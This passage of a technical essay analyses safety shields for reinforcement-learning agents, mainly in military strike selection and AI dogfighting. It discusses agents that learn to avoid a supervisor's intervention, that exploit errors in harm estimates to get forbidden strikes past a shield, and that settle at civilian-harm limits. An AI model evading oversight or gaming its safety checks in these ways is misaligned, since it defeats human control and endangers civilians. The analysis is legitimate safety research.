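| Shield in the loop, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Shield in the loop, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Shield in the loop, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

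The deployment-only veto in the first row reduced the policy's return by about a tenth. Without the shield, the policy could follow the forbidden parts of the path, just as the four-option agent could go back to strike A. Training with the shield and a weight of 1 recovered more than half of the lost return and cut command changes by more than half.

The same policy also depended heavily on the shield, and its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without it. With a weight of 10, the return was the same with and without the shield, so the designers could have had a policy that flew well on its own by giving up only 1.6% of the best return. A weight of 100 made the policy so cautious that it lost most of the benefit.

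Still, every policy violated the constraints once the shield was off, although those with larger weights had fewer violations. Again, a policy could violate the constraints without any change in its return.

Most of the improvement over the first row was also available without a shield in the loop. A small penalty for violations brought the shielded return to 210.3, and the difference from 214.1 is well within the variation between flights. This agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' findings on spacecraft. The shield made a much larger difference to training. It cut the share of steps with a violation from 67% to 0.2% and helped the policy learn from fewer steps, though each simulated step took about five times as long as in plain training. CPO, the constrained algorithm from 2017, never learned the task.

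They then flew each policy five times on a real drone. Each flight covered two figures of eight in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The policy with a deployment-only veto averaged 263.5. The policy trained with the shield in the loop and a weight of 1 averaged 316.1, 20% higher, and command changes fell from 237 to 200. The policy trained without a shield but with a penalty of 1 per violation came close, with a return of 311.7, and flew more smoothly, with command changes of 144.

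Chattering can also affect strike decisions. If a policy steers an aircraft towards a target inside a no-strike zone, the shield could repeatedly turn it back at the boundary, using up fuel and exposing the aircraft. The drone results suggest that a penalty in training would reduce this, although those experiments did not involve target selection.

### How much an override should cost

The four-option example shows why the size of the penalty matters. If the shield replaces A with B and the penalty for each override is 0.001, proposing A yields a reward of 7.999 and proposing B yields 8. Given unlimited training, the agent would settle on B. But this gap is a thousandth of the gap between B and C, so the push towards B is very weak, and random variation in real training could easily outweigh it. With a penalty of 1, proposing A yields only 7, and the agent soon stops proposing it.

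Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) penalized overrides much more heavily in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. When their shield blocks a proposal, a backup policy takes the robot to safety, but the data used for learning record the episode as ending at the override with a reward of −1. The agent therefore loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. If each step can earn up to 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, an override at the start forfeits up to 100 points. The four-option example has no later rewards, but proposing A still earns −1, compared with 8 for B.

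For this method they proved a guarantee about the policy *without* its shield. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{risk}(\hat{\pi}) \le \text{risk}(\mu) + \varepsilon$$

where the risk is the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state, π̂ is the learned policy, μ is the backup policy, and ε is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. The reasoning is short. The best policy in that task never triggers an override, because an override costs so much, and a policy close to the best can trigger few of them. Without overrides, the shield has nothing to do, so removing it makes no difference.

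The bound is useful only when training comes extremely close to the optimum. To add no more than 1% to the backup policy's risk, ε must be 0.01 or less, on a task whose total return may be as high as 100. With a neural network, engineers usually don't know the best possible return, so they can't measure how far the trained agent falls short of it.

The proof also requires the shield to leave at least one action unblocked in every state. Otherwise the agent may reach a state where an override is inevitable, and the reward it collects on the way there can outweigh the penalty. The four-option agent meets this condition because it can always hold fire, but a missile seconds from impact with no safe place within reach does not.

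Wagener and colleagues probably saw this failure in a test with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of the shield used a simple forecast of the height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the trained policies were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers thought this version had probably left some states with no permitted action. Shields that planned several steps ahead allowed a few violations in training but produced policies that stayed safe on their own.

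### Policies that rarely need their shield

If a run has no overrides, the agent's proposed actions were all executed, so the run would have gone the same way without the shield. Engineers can therefore learn something about dependence from the override log without switching the shield off. An empty log is better evidence than a full one, because some shields intervene early, even when no violation would have followed. In two-dimensional docking, the explicit smallest-correction shield made 135 corrections per run to agents trained with penalties for violations. With the shield off, those agents exceeded the speed limit for only about one step per run.

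Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning When to Act* that their shield rarely intervened. The group, which includes researchers from the US Naval Academy and the Naval Research Laboratory, trained policies to balance simulated systems and choose how long to wait before the next command. Each override carried a penalty of 100 points, compared with a few points for an ordinary step. The shield intervened in 0.04% of decisions on the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. It never intervened on a simulated three-dimensional quadcopter, even when the researchers changed the drone's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust.

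On the cart-pole, a change in mass did matter. When the system was 30% lighter than in training, the shield overrode 13.9% of decisions. Every episode still ended safely, but engineers could not have predicted the override rate from a log of the original system, because an override log is evidence only about conditions like those in which it was recorded. Varying the mass by up to 40% during training removed the problem.

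Haroon and colleagues also trained policies with neither the shield nor its penalty. These policies waited less time between commands on the three simpler systems, and strayed noticeably further from the target position on two of the three. This experiment shows that the shield and penalty helped training, but it doesn't measure dependence, because no policy trained with the shield was tested without it.

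*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) presents a method for training policies that will run without a shield. The network learns by imitating demonstrations instead of maximising a reward. After each imitation step, several safety steps adjust the network towards the safe actions nearest to its own, so it learns the corrections a shield would otherwise make. In a simulated car race, the method cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, with the same lap time as plain imitation. Adding a penalty to the imitation objective, even at the best weight, left about six times as many violations as this method.

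Under certain assumptions, the method has been proven to produce safe actions in the states in the training data, but not in every state the policy may encounter later. The racing policies did not satisfy those assumptions, and Cao and Borrelli attribute the improvement to better data collected during training. A 1% rate is a large improvement for a policy running without a shield, but still far from what a working shield can guarantee.

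### When dependence matters

If the shield is always on and works as designed, dependence causes no violations, because the shield's guarantee covers any policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept dependence for this reason and advise against ever removing the shield. Dependence becomes a problem when the shield fails, someone uses the policy elsewhere, or the rules change.

Suppose the shield fails unnoticed in a fraction *f* of missions, and the policy breaks the rule in a fraction *v* of missions when it runs alone. If failures are unrelated to the situation, the overall rate of violations is

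$$P(\text{violation}) = f \times v$$

If the shield fails in one mission out of 1,000, the four-option agent that proposes strike A half the time would launch it in one mission out of 2,000, while an agent that proposes A only 1% of the time would launch it in one out of 100,000. In war, the shield's failures may well be related to the situation, since jamming could disable its sensors and confuse the policy at the same moment.

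Engineers can wire the weapon so that it fires only on a positive signal from the shield. If the shield stops working, the weapon can't fire, so the agent's dependence on it leads to failed missions rather than deaths, at least where holding fire is safe. This doesn't help when the shield is running on bad data, such as a map that leaves out a hospital. A policy that had learned to recognise and avoid hospitals from its own camera might still not propose the strike, but one that had relied on the shield to do this would lack that second safeguard.

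Anyone with access to a trained policy can copy it, so a contractor might move a successful policy to another aircraft whose shield is weaker or covers different rules, and cite the policy's clean record. But the policy achieved that record with the original shield in place. The unpunished spacecraft agents would have looked like the best candidates for reuse, with a 96% success rate under the shield, but they docked in about a fifth of runs without it.

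Even an independent policy can come to need its shield when a rule changes. Suppose penalties for overrides have taught an agent to propose strike B every time, with a harm of 4.9, and the commander lowers the harm limit from 5 to 4. The updated shield now blocks B in every episode, and if the fallback is to hold fire, the return drops from 8 to 0. The agent is then in the same position as a policy with a deployment-only veto, and switching off the shield would lead to a violation every time. If the commander instead raises the limit to 7, the agent keeps launching B and misses the two extra points for A, but breaks no rule.

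Hamilton et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. tested their policies under the constraints used in training, so their results don't show how large such losses are in practice. Varying the harm limit during training might help, much as varying the mass helped Haroon et al.'s policies, but the policy would need the current limit as an input. The four-option agent could then learn to propose B under a limit of 5 and C under a limit of 4. The policy would have no input for a rule that nobody anticipated, such as a ban on striking a newly protected kind of site, so the shield alone would have to enforce it until the policy was retrained.

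## Does a policy trained behind a shield settle at its limit?

An agent that has learned to propose strike B every time doesn't depend on its shield, because the shield has nothing to block. But strike B has an estimated harm of 4.9, and the rule forbids anything above 5. The agent has *settled at the limit*, meaning it obeys the rule but stays as close to the forbidden region as the reward makes worthwhile. A theorem about shielded training helps predict when this will happen.

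### The best return that any safe policy can reach

Oh and colleagues, who compared CPO with shielded training on a simulated car, proved that under ideal conditions a shield lowers performance no more than the rule it enforces does. Engineers often assume that a shield lowers performance by taking options away.

Their *safe set*, the states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, is like the winning region of a synthesised shield, but they define it for the system itself instead of an abstraction. In each state s of that set, the safe actions A_safe(s) are those that cannot lead out of it. A shield φ turns the proposed action a into the executed action φ(s, a), and it is *perfect* if

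$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition means the shield never lets an unsafe action through. The second means it never changes a safe one, so a perfect shield is also least restrictive.

Oh and colleagues proved that the best achievable expected return is the same whether designers consider only policies that never take an unsafe action or train an ordinary learning algorithm that may propose any action with the shield on. If a trained policy is within ε of the best shielded return, its executed actions are also within ε of the best safe return.

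The proof is short. Let V(s) be the best return that the agent can achieve from state s. With the shield on, it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] \right\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions and leaves safe ones alone. The actions that the agent can bring about are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the equation becomes

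$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] \right\}$$

which is the equation for the best safe policy. It has only one solution, because a discount factor below one shrinks the gap between any two candidates each time you apply the right-hand side to them. Both problems therefore have the same best return. The shortfall ε carries over because the return in shielded training already comes from the executed actions.

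In the four-option example, an agent trained with the shield in the loop learns to get B executed whatever the fallback is. Proposing B, C or holding fire always earns 8, 7 or 0. Proposing A, which the shield blocks, earns 0 if the fallback is holding fire, 7 if it is C and 8 if it is B, so the best return is 8 in every case. With a veto added only at deployment, the return was 0, 7 or 8, depending on the fallback.

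The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set, and the environment, rewards and shield to stay the same over time. It describes the policy that training approaches if the learning algorithm converges, which engineers usually can't prove for a neural network. In the car experiments, though, the shielded policies ended with returns at least as high as those of the unshielded ones. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying with the most permissive shield available.

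### Where the best permitted action lies

The theorem does not mention limits, but it has a consequence for them. If training behind a perfect shield leads to the best permitted policy, the agent will settle at the limit whenever the best permitted actions are there. Suppose an agent makes a single decision about how much estimated harm h to cause, for which it earns a reward r(h), under a cap c. Training then solves

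$$\max_{h}\; r(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \le c$$

If the reward rises with harm up to the cap, the solution is h = c. If the reward peaks at a lower level of harm, the agent chooses that level and the cap makes no difference. For example, if strike C earned 9 instead of 7, the agent would launch C, with an estimated harm of 0.5, under the same rule.

Actions that earn a higher mission reward can easily cause more harm too. In Arkin's convoy scenario, the bomb was far more likely than the missile to destroy the target, but it endangered people over a much wider area. But the most effective strike on a launcher standing alone in a desert may harm nobody.

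Policies trained behind a shield settled at its limit in some robot experiments but not in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studied shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In one task, a point mass had to find the shortest path to a goal past obstacles, so the best actions for the task usually lay outside the safe set. Two training methods converged to actions on the set's boundary. In two other tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a quadcopter, the safe set was centred on the balance point, so the policies could reach good actions well inside the boundary.

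Markgraf and colleagues also compared two ways of building the shield into training. Engineers can treat the shield as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy, which lets the learning algorithm calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. The best achievable return is the same either way, so engineers can't move the policy away from the limit by switching between the two. Treating the shield as part of the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

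### When the shield's corrections hold the policy at the limit

A policy can also end up at the limit even when actions below it would earn more reward. Suppose the shield cuts every strike with an estimated harm above 5 back to exactly 5, and the reward peaks at a harm of 2. Proposals with a harm of 6, 7 and 8 all lead to the same executed strike and earn the same reward. An agent whose first proposals fall in this range has no evidence that less harm would earn more, unless its random exploration reaches below 5.

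Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. They illustrated it with one state in the quadcopter task, where the best action was safe. After 50 updates, a policy trained with the shield as part of the environment was still proposing unsafe actions, which the shield replaced with safe actions other than the best one. The problem is worst when the agent's estimate of future rewards is perfect, because the estimate is then exactly the same for all unsafe actions that the shield replaces with the same safe action.

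A penalty that grows with the size of the correction pushes the agent's actions back towards the safe set, and once they are inside, the agent can learn the best action from the reward. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with an algorithm that draws its actions at random. The penalty greatly improved returns on the pendulum and the quadcopter, where the best actions are inside the safe set. It slightly reduced returns on the shortest-path task, where the best actions are at the boundary of that set.

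*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) tests a shield on a system that must reach a target point inside a disk without leaving the disk. When the shield was placed around an untrained controller, some runs got stuck at a point on the disk's edge where the controller's commands and the shield's corrections cancelled out. After training with the shield, every run converged to the target point. Training can therefore move a system away from the limit if the goal is well inside the permitted region.

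### Errors in the harm estimate

Settling at the limit would be harmless if the harm estimate were exact. Suppose instead that the true harm equals the estimate plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ. For a strike with estimated harm ĥ, the probability that the true harm exceeds the cap of 5 is

$$P(\text{true harm} > 5) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{5-\hat{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

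where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, strike B exceeds the cap 46% of the time. For strike C the probability is about three in a million. The shield permits both, and after 100 launches of B its log would show no violations, although about 46 of the strikes would have caused more harm than the rule allows.

A better estimator helps B very little. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the true harm would still exceed the cap in 16% of launches. Reducing that to below 1% would require a standard deviation of about 0.04, less than 1% of B's estimated harm.

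Errors can also make forbidden strikes attractive. Suppose that strike A's true harm is 6 but that its estimate varies from one episode to the next with a standard deviation of 1, while the estimates for B and C stay fixed. The estimate for A then falls below 5 in 16% of episodes, and in those the shield lets A through. If the shield otherwise substitutes B, proposing A earns

$$0.16 \times 10 + 0.84 \times 8 \approx 8.3$$

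on average, compared with 8 for proposing B. The agent learns to propose A every time and launches it exactly when the estimate is wrong. It doesn't need to know anything about the errors for this to happen, since the reward favours the proposal anyway. If the fallback is to hold fire, proposing A earns only about 1.6, and the agent keeps to B.

The theorem assumes a perfect shield, so it leaves out such errors. In the car experiments, the shield that relied on a learned safety estimate let some violations through. Oh and colleagues had tried several thresholds for that estimate and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations. They do not report how close to the limit the policy was driving when the violations happened, so the experiment shows the effect of estimation error but not how much of that effect came from the policy settling at the limit. Using the most permissive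 shield, as they advise, maximises return but leaves the least room for error.

### Moving the policy away from the limit

Penalizing overrides worked well against dependence on the shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy that is optimal under such a penalty never proposes an action that the shield would correct. The shield already leaves strike B uncorrected, so B incurs no penalty however heavily the designers weight overrides, and the agent keeps launching it. The penalty does help in the example with the varying estimate, where the shield overrides 84% of the proposals of A. A penalty of about 0.4 per override is enough there to make B the better proposal, though the agent still ends up at the limit.

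Lowering the cap to 3 makes the shield block B, so the agent learns to launch C instead and earns one point less reward. Designers can calculate the cap they need from the estimator's error. If the standard deviation is 1, a cap of 5 − 2.33 = 2.67 keeps the probability of exceeding a true harm of 5 below 1%. But if some strikes with an estimated harm just under the new cap earn more than C, the agent will settle there instead. The margin doesn't prevent this, but it makes it much safer, since a strike estimated at 3 has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 5.

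Alternatively, the designers can subtract a charge λ from the reward for every unit of estimated harm. Strike B is then worth 8 − 4.9λ and strike C is worth 7 − 0.5λ, so the agent prefers C as soon as

$$\lambda > \frac{8-7}{4.9-0.5} \approx 0.23$$

| Change to training | Value of proposing B | Value of proposing C | Strike learned | Chance that true harm exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | B | 46% |
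| Penalty of any size for overrides | 8 | 7 | B | 46% |
| Cap lowered to 3, fallback of holding fire | 0 | 7 | C | About 0.0003% |
| Charge of 0.1 per unit of harm | 7.51 | 6.95 | B | 46% |
| Charge of 0.3 per unit of harm | 6.53 | 6.85 | C | About 0.0003% |

The penalty works here only because the shield is also on. Without the shield, a penalty of 0.3 leaves strike A worth 8.2, more than either of the other strikes, and the agent would prefer C to A only if the penalty were above 0.55.

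How gradually a charge reduces harm depends on how the reward grows with harm. If every extra unit of harm brings the same extra reward, the agent drops from the cap to zero harm once the charge per unit exceeds that reward. If each extra unit brings less reward than the last, the agent reduces harm gradually as the charge rises. With a reward of 4√h, for example, where h is the harm, the agent stays at the cap of 5 until the charge reaches about 0.9, then chooses a harm of 4 at a charge of 1 and a harm of 1 at a charge of 2.

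The charge is also relevant to the duty in Article 57 to choose the least harmful of several objectives with a similar military advantage. If rewards of 8 and 7 count as similar, strike B may be unlawful even though it is under the cap, because C was available. A cap can't express this comparison, but a charge makes the agent weigh harm against reward for every strike. Somebody still has to decide how many mission points to deduct for each unit of civilian harm, and if a target's reward is high enough, the agent will still cause harm up to the cap.

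### Algorithms that ignore overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that agents trained with some learning algorithms do not adapt to a shield, unlike those discussed so far. The paper defines a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds to the usual description of a task the probability P_A(a | π, s) that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. A shield can modify actions in this way, as can a human supervisor who interrupts the agent, or damage that makes a robot's arm move differently from the command.

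Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement-learning algorithms, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just recorded towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term assumes that in the next state the agent can take the action with the highest value, even if the shield would block it. If the algorithm records executed actions, the overrides don't affect its calculations. Langlois and Everitt proved that it then learns the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions, provided that the system executes every action in every state repeatedly during training.

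An algorithm that maximises reward directly behaves differently. Evolution strategies, for instance, test many versions of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. They don't model individual steps, so a policy that triggers overrides that reduce reward scores badly.

Suppose the four-option agent trains with a shield that is on in nine episodes out of ten and makes the agent hold fire when it proposes A. Q-learning records a reward of 10 each time the system executes A, so it values A at 10 and B at 8. The agent therefore keeps proposing A, for an average return of 1. A direct reward maximiser would choose B, because proposing B returns 8 while proposing A returns an average of 1.

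If the shield is on in every episode, the system never executes A, and the proof no longer applies. Q-learning's estimate for A then stays at its initial value. The agent learns to propose B if that value is 0, but proposes A forever if it is 20.

This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which also covers Q-learning. In their set-up, the algorithm records the *proposed* action with the reward the executed action earned. Q-learning then treats the override as part of the environment and adapts to it. What the algorithm records can therefore determine whether the agent takes its shield into account.

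Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a grid where an agent walks to a goal and can drink whisky on the way. Drinking earns a small reward, but afterwards random actions often replace the agent's own, which makes the goal harder to reach. To make learning easier, they shrank the original grid and biased the random moves away from the goal. They trained each algorithm 15 times.

| Algorithm | How it treats modified actions | Drinks the whisky? |
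|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for them in later steps only | No |
| Evolution strategy | Accounts for them fully | No |

Sarsa resembles Q-learning but values the next state by one particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and empirical Sarsa uses the action the system executes. Earlier researchers had suspected that algorithms ignore modifications if they can learn from another policy's data, as Q-learning can. Virtual Sarsa disproves this, because it evaluates its own policy and an agent trained with it still drinks the whisky.

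The algorithms that adapt do better in this test. However, adapting can include learning to avoid intervention, which algorithms that ignore overrides have no incentive to do. Langlois and Everitt consider the ignoring algorithms arguably preferable in such cases, even though they earn less, because their repeated attempts at a forbidden action let the overseer see that the reward is faulty. A designer of a targeting agent would have to weigh this benefit against the lower performance, since an agent that ignores its shield has the same problem as one with a deployment-only veto. The risk of an agent learning to avoid intervention is smaller with a shield that checks every action in every state than with a supervisor who watches only some of the time.

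### A touchdown game between two robots

All the results above concern a single agent, but a targeting agent has an opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended Oh and colleagues' theorem to two-player games. In its main example, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

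They measure how far an opponent can take advantage of a policy by its *exploitability*:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = V^* - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi')$$

Here V* is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play, and J(π, π′) is the result of policy π against opponent π′. A policy with zero exploitability guarantees V* against any opponent. If both players have such policies, neither can gain by switching, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

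By the theorem, if both players train to an equilibrium behind perfect shields, their executed policies are also an equilibrium of the original game, as long as both stay within their safe policies. Otherwise, a player could gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged, so that player could have made the same switch during training, and the trained pair would not have been an equilibrium.

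The theorem therefore does not cover an opponent that may break the safety rules. Wu and colleagues' tournament gives some evidence about such opponents, because it included robots without shields. Each method had five training runs and played 31,200 games in each version of the game. In the asymmetric version, one robot attacks a line and the other defends it until time runs out.

| Training method | Games won, symmetric | Games without a violation, symmetric | Games won, asymmetric | Games without a violation, asymmetric |
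|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in training and use | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| A violation ends the training episode | 56% | 84% | 68% | 70% |
| The same, with a shield added at deployment | 51% | 88% | 46% | 69% |
| CPO | 38% | 65% | 22% | 47% |
| CPO, with a shield added at deployment | 41% | 84% | 31% | 71% |

The robot trained with its shield won most often. In the asymmetric game, the second-best method won almost a third fewer games when the researchers added a shield at deployment, and it was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a shield keep proposing unsafe moves, so the shield intervenes often and disrupts their play. Even the best robot broke a safety rule in a tenth of its symmetric games, because its shield was a learned approximation of a perfect one.

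In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent in the tournament had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the robot trained with a shield. Against the other methods, the gap was between 54 and 75 points. Some opponents had no shield, so the robot did well against reckless play. But none of them had been trained specifically to beat it, so 11 points is only a lower bound on its exploitability.

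A real robot also ran the policies against a human opponent. The robot trained with a shield scored seven touchdowns and committed two violations in ten rounds as attacker, and it held the line seven times with one violation in ten rounds as defender. The CPO robot committed a violation in every round as attacker. These samples are small, though the human used moves that the robots had not encountered in training.

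### An enemy who knows the limit

A player who breaks a safety rule in the touchdown game loses immediately, but an enemy in war can break the rules and keep fighting, and can also use the other side's rules for protection. The best-known way is to place forces near hospitals, schools or homes, so that attacking those forces would cause too much civilian harm. Neither theorem covers this, and Wu and colleagues' experiments do not test it, but the four-option example gives an idea of what would follow.

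Suppose the enemy knows the cap is 5 and can raise the estimated harm of a strike by moving the target closer to civilians. The shield blocks strike B if its estimated harm rises by slightly more than 0.1 units, but blocks strike C only if the rise is more than 4.5. An agent that settles at the limit is therefore the easiest to stop, because its preferred strike has almost no margin below the cap.

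If the agent receives the current harm estimates and was trained on varying ones, it can switch to C when the enemy protects B, and the return falls from 8 to 7. If it always proposes B and the fallback is to hold fire, the return falls to 0. An enemy who can add 5 units in total can block both strikes, so no policy under this cap earns any return.

A penalty for harm makes the agent harder to stop, but the enemy can still influence its choice. At a penalty of 0.3 per unit of harm, the agent prefers C to B by only 0.32 points. If the enemy adds 1.1 units of harm to C, raising its estimated harm from 0.5 to 1.6, the agent goes back to B, whose estimated harm is 4.9. The strike it launches then has almost ten times the estimated harm of the original C.

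The commander could respond by raising the cap, but this gives the enemy a reason to put more civilians at risk. If the cap rises to 7, strike A becomes available again, and the enemy can protect its target by adding slightly more than one unit of harm. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military targets, but it also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards those civilians. The enemy's conduct alone would therefore not justify a higher cap.

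Keeping the cap secret would help less if the agent settles at it. An enemy who could estimate harm in roughly the same way would see many strikes with estimated harm just below 5 and none above, and could infer the rule. Strikes chosen under a penalty for harm would be less likely to cluster below a single number.

An enemy who adapts also breaks the assumption that the environment stays the same. The shield can still block every strike whose current estimate is above the cap, but a policy that was optimal against last month's enemy deployments may do poorly now. Wu and colleagues dealt with changing opponents by training their robots against randomly chosen earlier versions of the policies in about a third of the simulated games. Engineers could similarly train a targeting agent against a simulated enemy that moves its forces, and the agent would probably learn to keep strikes like C in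 reserve. They could not claim zero exploitability for it, because that theorem assumes the opponent also follows safe policies, and an enemy who parks launchers beside a hospital does not.

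## Learned fighter pilots under flight and engagement rules

The best documented military agents trained by reinforcement learning fly fighter aircraft. Like the robots in the touchdown game, they face an opponent who reacts. They are targeting agents only in a narrow sense, because they learned when to attack but didn't have to learn which aircraft to attack, since the only other one was always the enemy.

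DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials between November 2019 and August 2020 to test whether software could learn to dogfight, or manoeuvre at close range to get a shot at another aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the eight teams that entered.

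APL trained its strongest agent by self-play. The newest version fought a pool of frozen earlier versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, the software added a copy to the pool and training continued. Heron Systems, the small Maryland company that eventually won, trained its agent on about four billion simulated dogfights, according to the newsletter article *AI Versus Ace*.

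The simulator had no trigger. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

so it was 0.4 at 2,000 feet and reached its maximum of 1 at 500 feet. Closer than that, it dropped to zero. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet.

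### What Lockheed Martin put in the reward

Lockheed Martin's team came second and published its design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). The team trained three policies that each controlled the aircraft 50 times a second, and a fourth, the selector, that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three maneuvered to get behind the enemy and stay there, and the other two were mainly for shooting.

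An untrained agent almost never scores a hit, so the team added rewards for useful steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. At each step, the selector earned up to 5 points for having the enemy in its sights at a suitable range and lost up to 5 when the enemy had it in theirs. It also lost a little for pointing away from the enemy. For flying low, it received

$$r_{\text{deck}} = \frac{-4}{1+e^{(h-1300)/20}}$$

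where *h* is the height in feet. This penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. It has to start above the floor because, at 50 decisions a second, discounting takes away almost two thirds of the weight of a loss only two seconds ahead.

A fixed penalty discourages low flying without forbidding it. At 1,200 feet, a selector with the enemy in its sights earns 5 points and loses almost 4, so it still gains by taking the shot. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final event never lost by flying below the floor in 300 test fights. A later version with the same kind of penalty lost that way three times, as did a version that penalized low flying in its component policies but not in its selector. No shield stopped an agent that was about to crash. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the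 last day of the trials.

Only the policy that tried to get behind the enemy lost points for coming too close, and only when it approached from behind. The two shooting policies had no such penalty and learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

The reward may also explain why Lockheed Martin lost the final to Heron, 16 kills to 4. Its agent tended to break off head-on attacks at about 800 feet, while Heron's continued theirs. Pope and colleagues suspect they caused this by giving the aircraft ten times their normal health during training, which made quick kills less valuable than a good position. Their formulas suggest that the reward for aiming also contributed, because at 800 feet it had dropped to about 2% of its full value, while the simulator's damage rate was at 88% of its maximum. If so, the agent kept its distance because of how the team had rewarded shooting, not because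 of any safety rule.

### A winning tactic that human training forbids

Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. DeMay and colleagues note that the agents had an unrealistic advantage because they always knew the exact state of both aircraft.

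Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that human training contests would not allow this, because pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly.

The rules then in force largely support the criticism. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) set a minimum separation of 500 feet for most air-to-air training. Pilots could approach each other head-on, but they had to stop any gun attack at an aspect above 135 degrees once within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's angle measured from the target's tail, from 0 degrees directly behind to 180 degrees head-on. The simulator counted hits only within 3,000 feet, so every head-on hit in the trials would have broken this rule, even if the aircraft then passed at a safe distance.

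These training rules protect the pilots on both sides, and they don't make a head-on gun attack unlawful in war. But they affect how to read the 5–0 result. DeMay and colleagues describe Banger's tactics as similar to standard F-16 manoeuvres, which pilots practise under these rules. In terms of the four-option example, the agent could launch strike A against an opponent who had learned to fight without it. The Washington Times (2024) later reported that the agent in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

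### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) moved learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that early sorties used simulated adversaries and weapons. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

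This time the developers included safety rules in training. According to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the safety requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits and avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft. The "ethical requirements" covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the earlier simulations had also lacked a rule against overloading the airframe, and that the developers added one before the flights.

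Officials have not explained publicly how they built these rules into training. They could have used fixed penalties, a cost budget or a shield in the simulator, each of which would support different guarantees. According to the update, the team trained and tested agents for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods", so the claim of compliance is based on tests, not a proof.

During the flights, safety pilots on board could disengage the agent, and a pilot would then fly the aircraft. This veto applied only in deployment, and a human exercised it instead of software. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, mentions no automatic filter between the agent and the controls.

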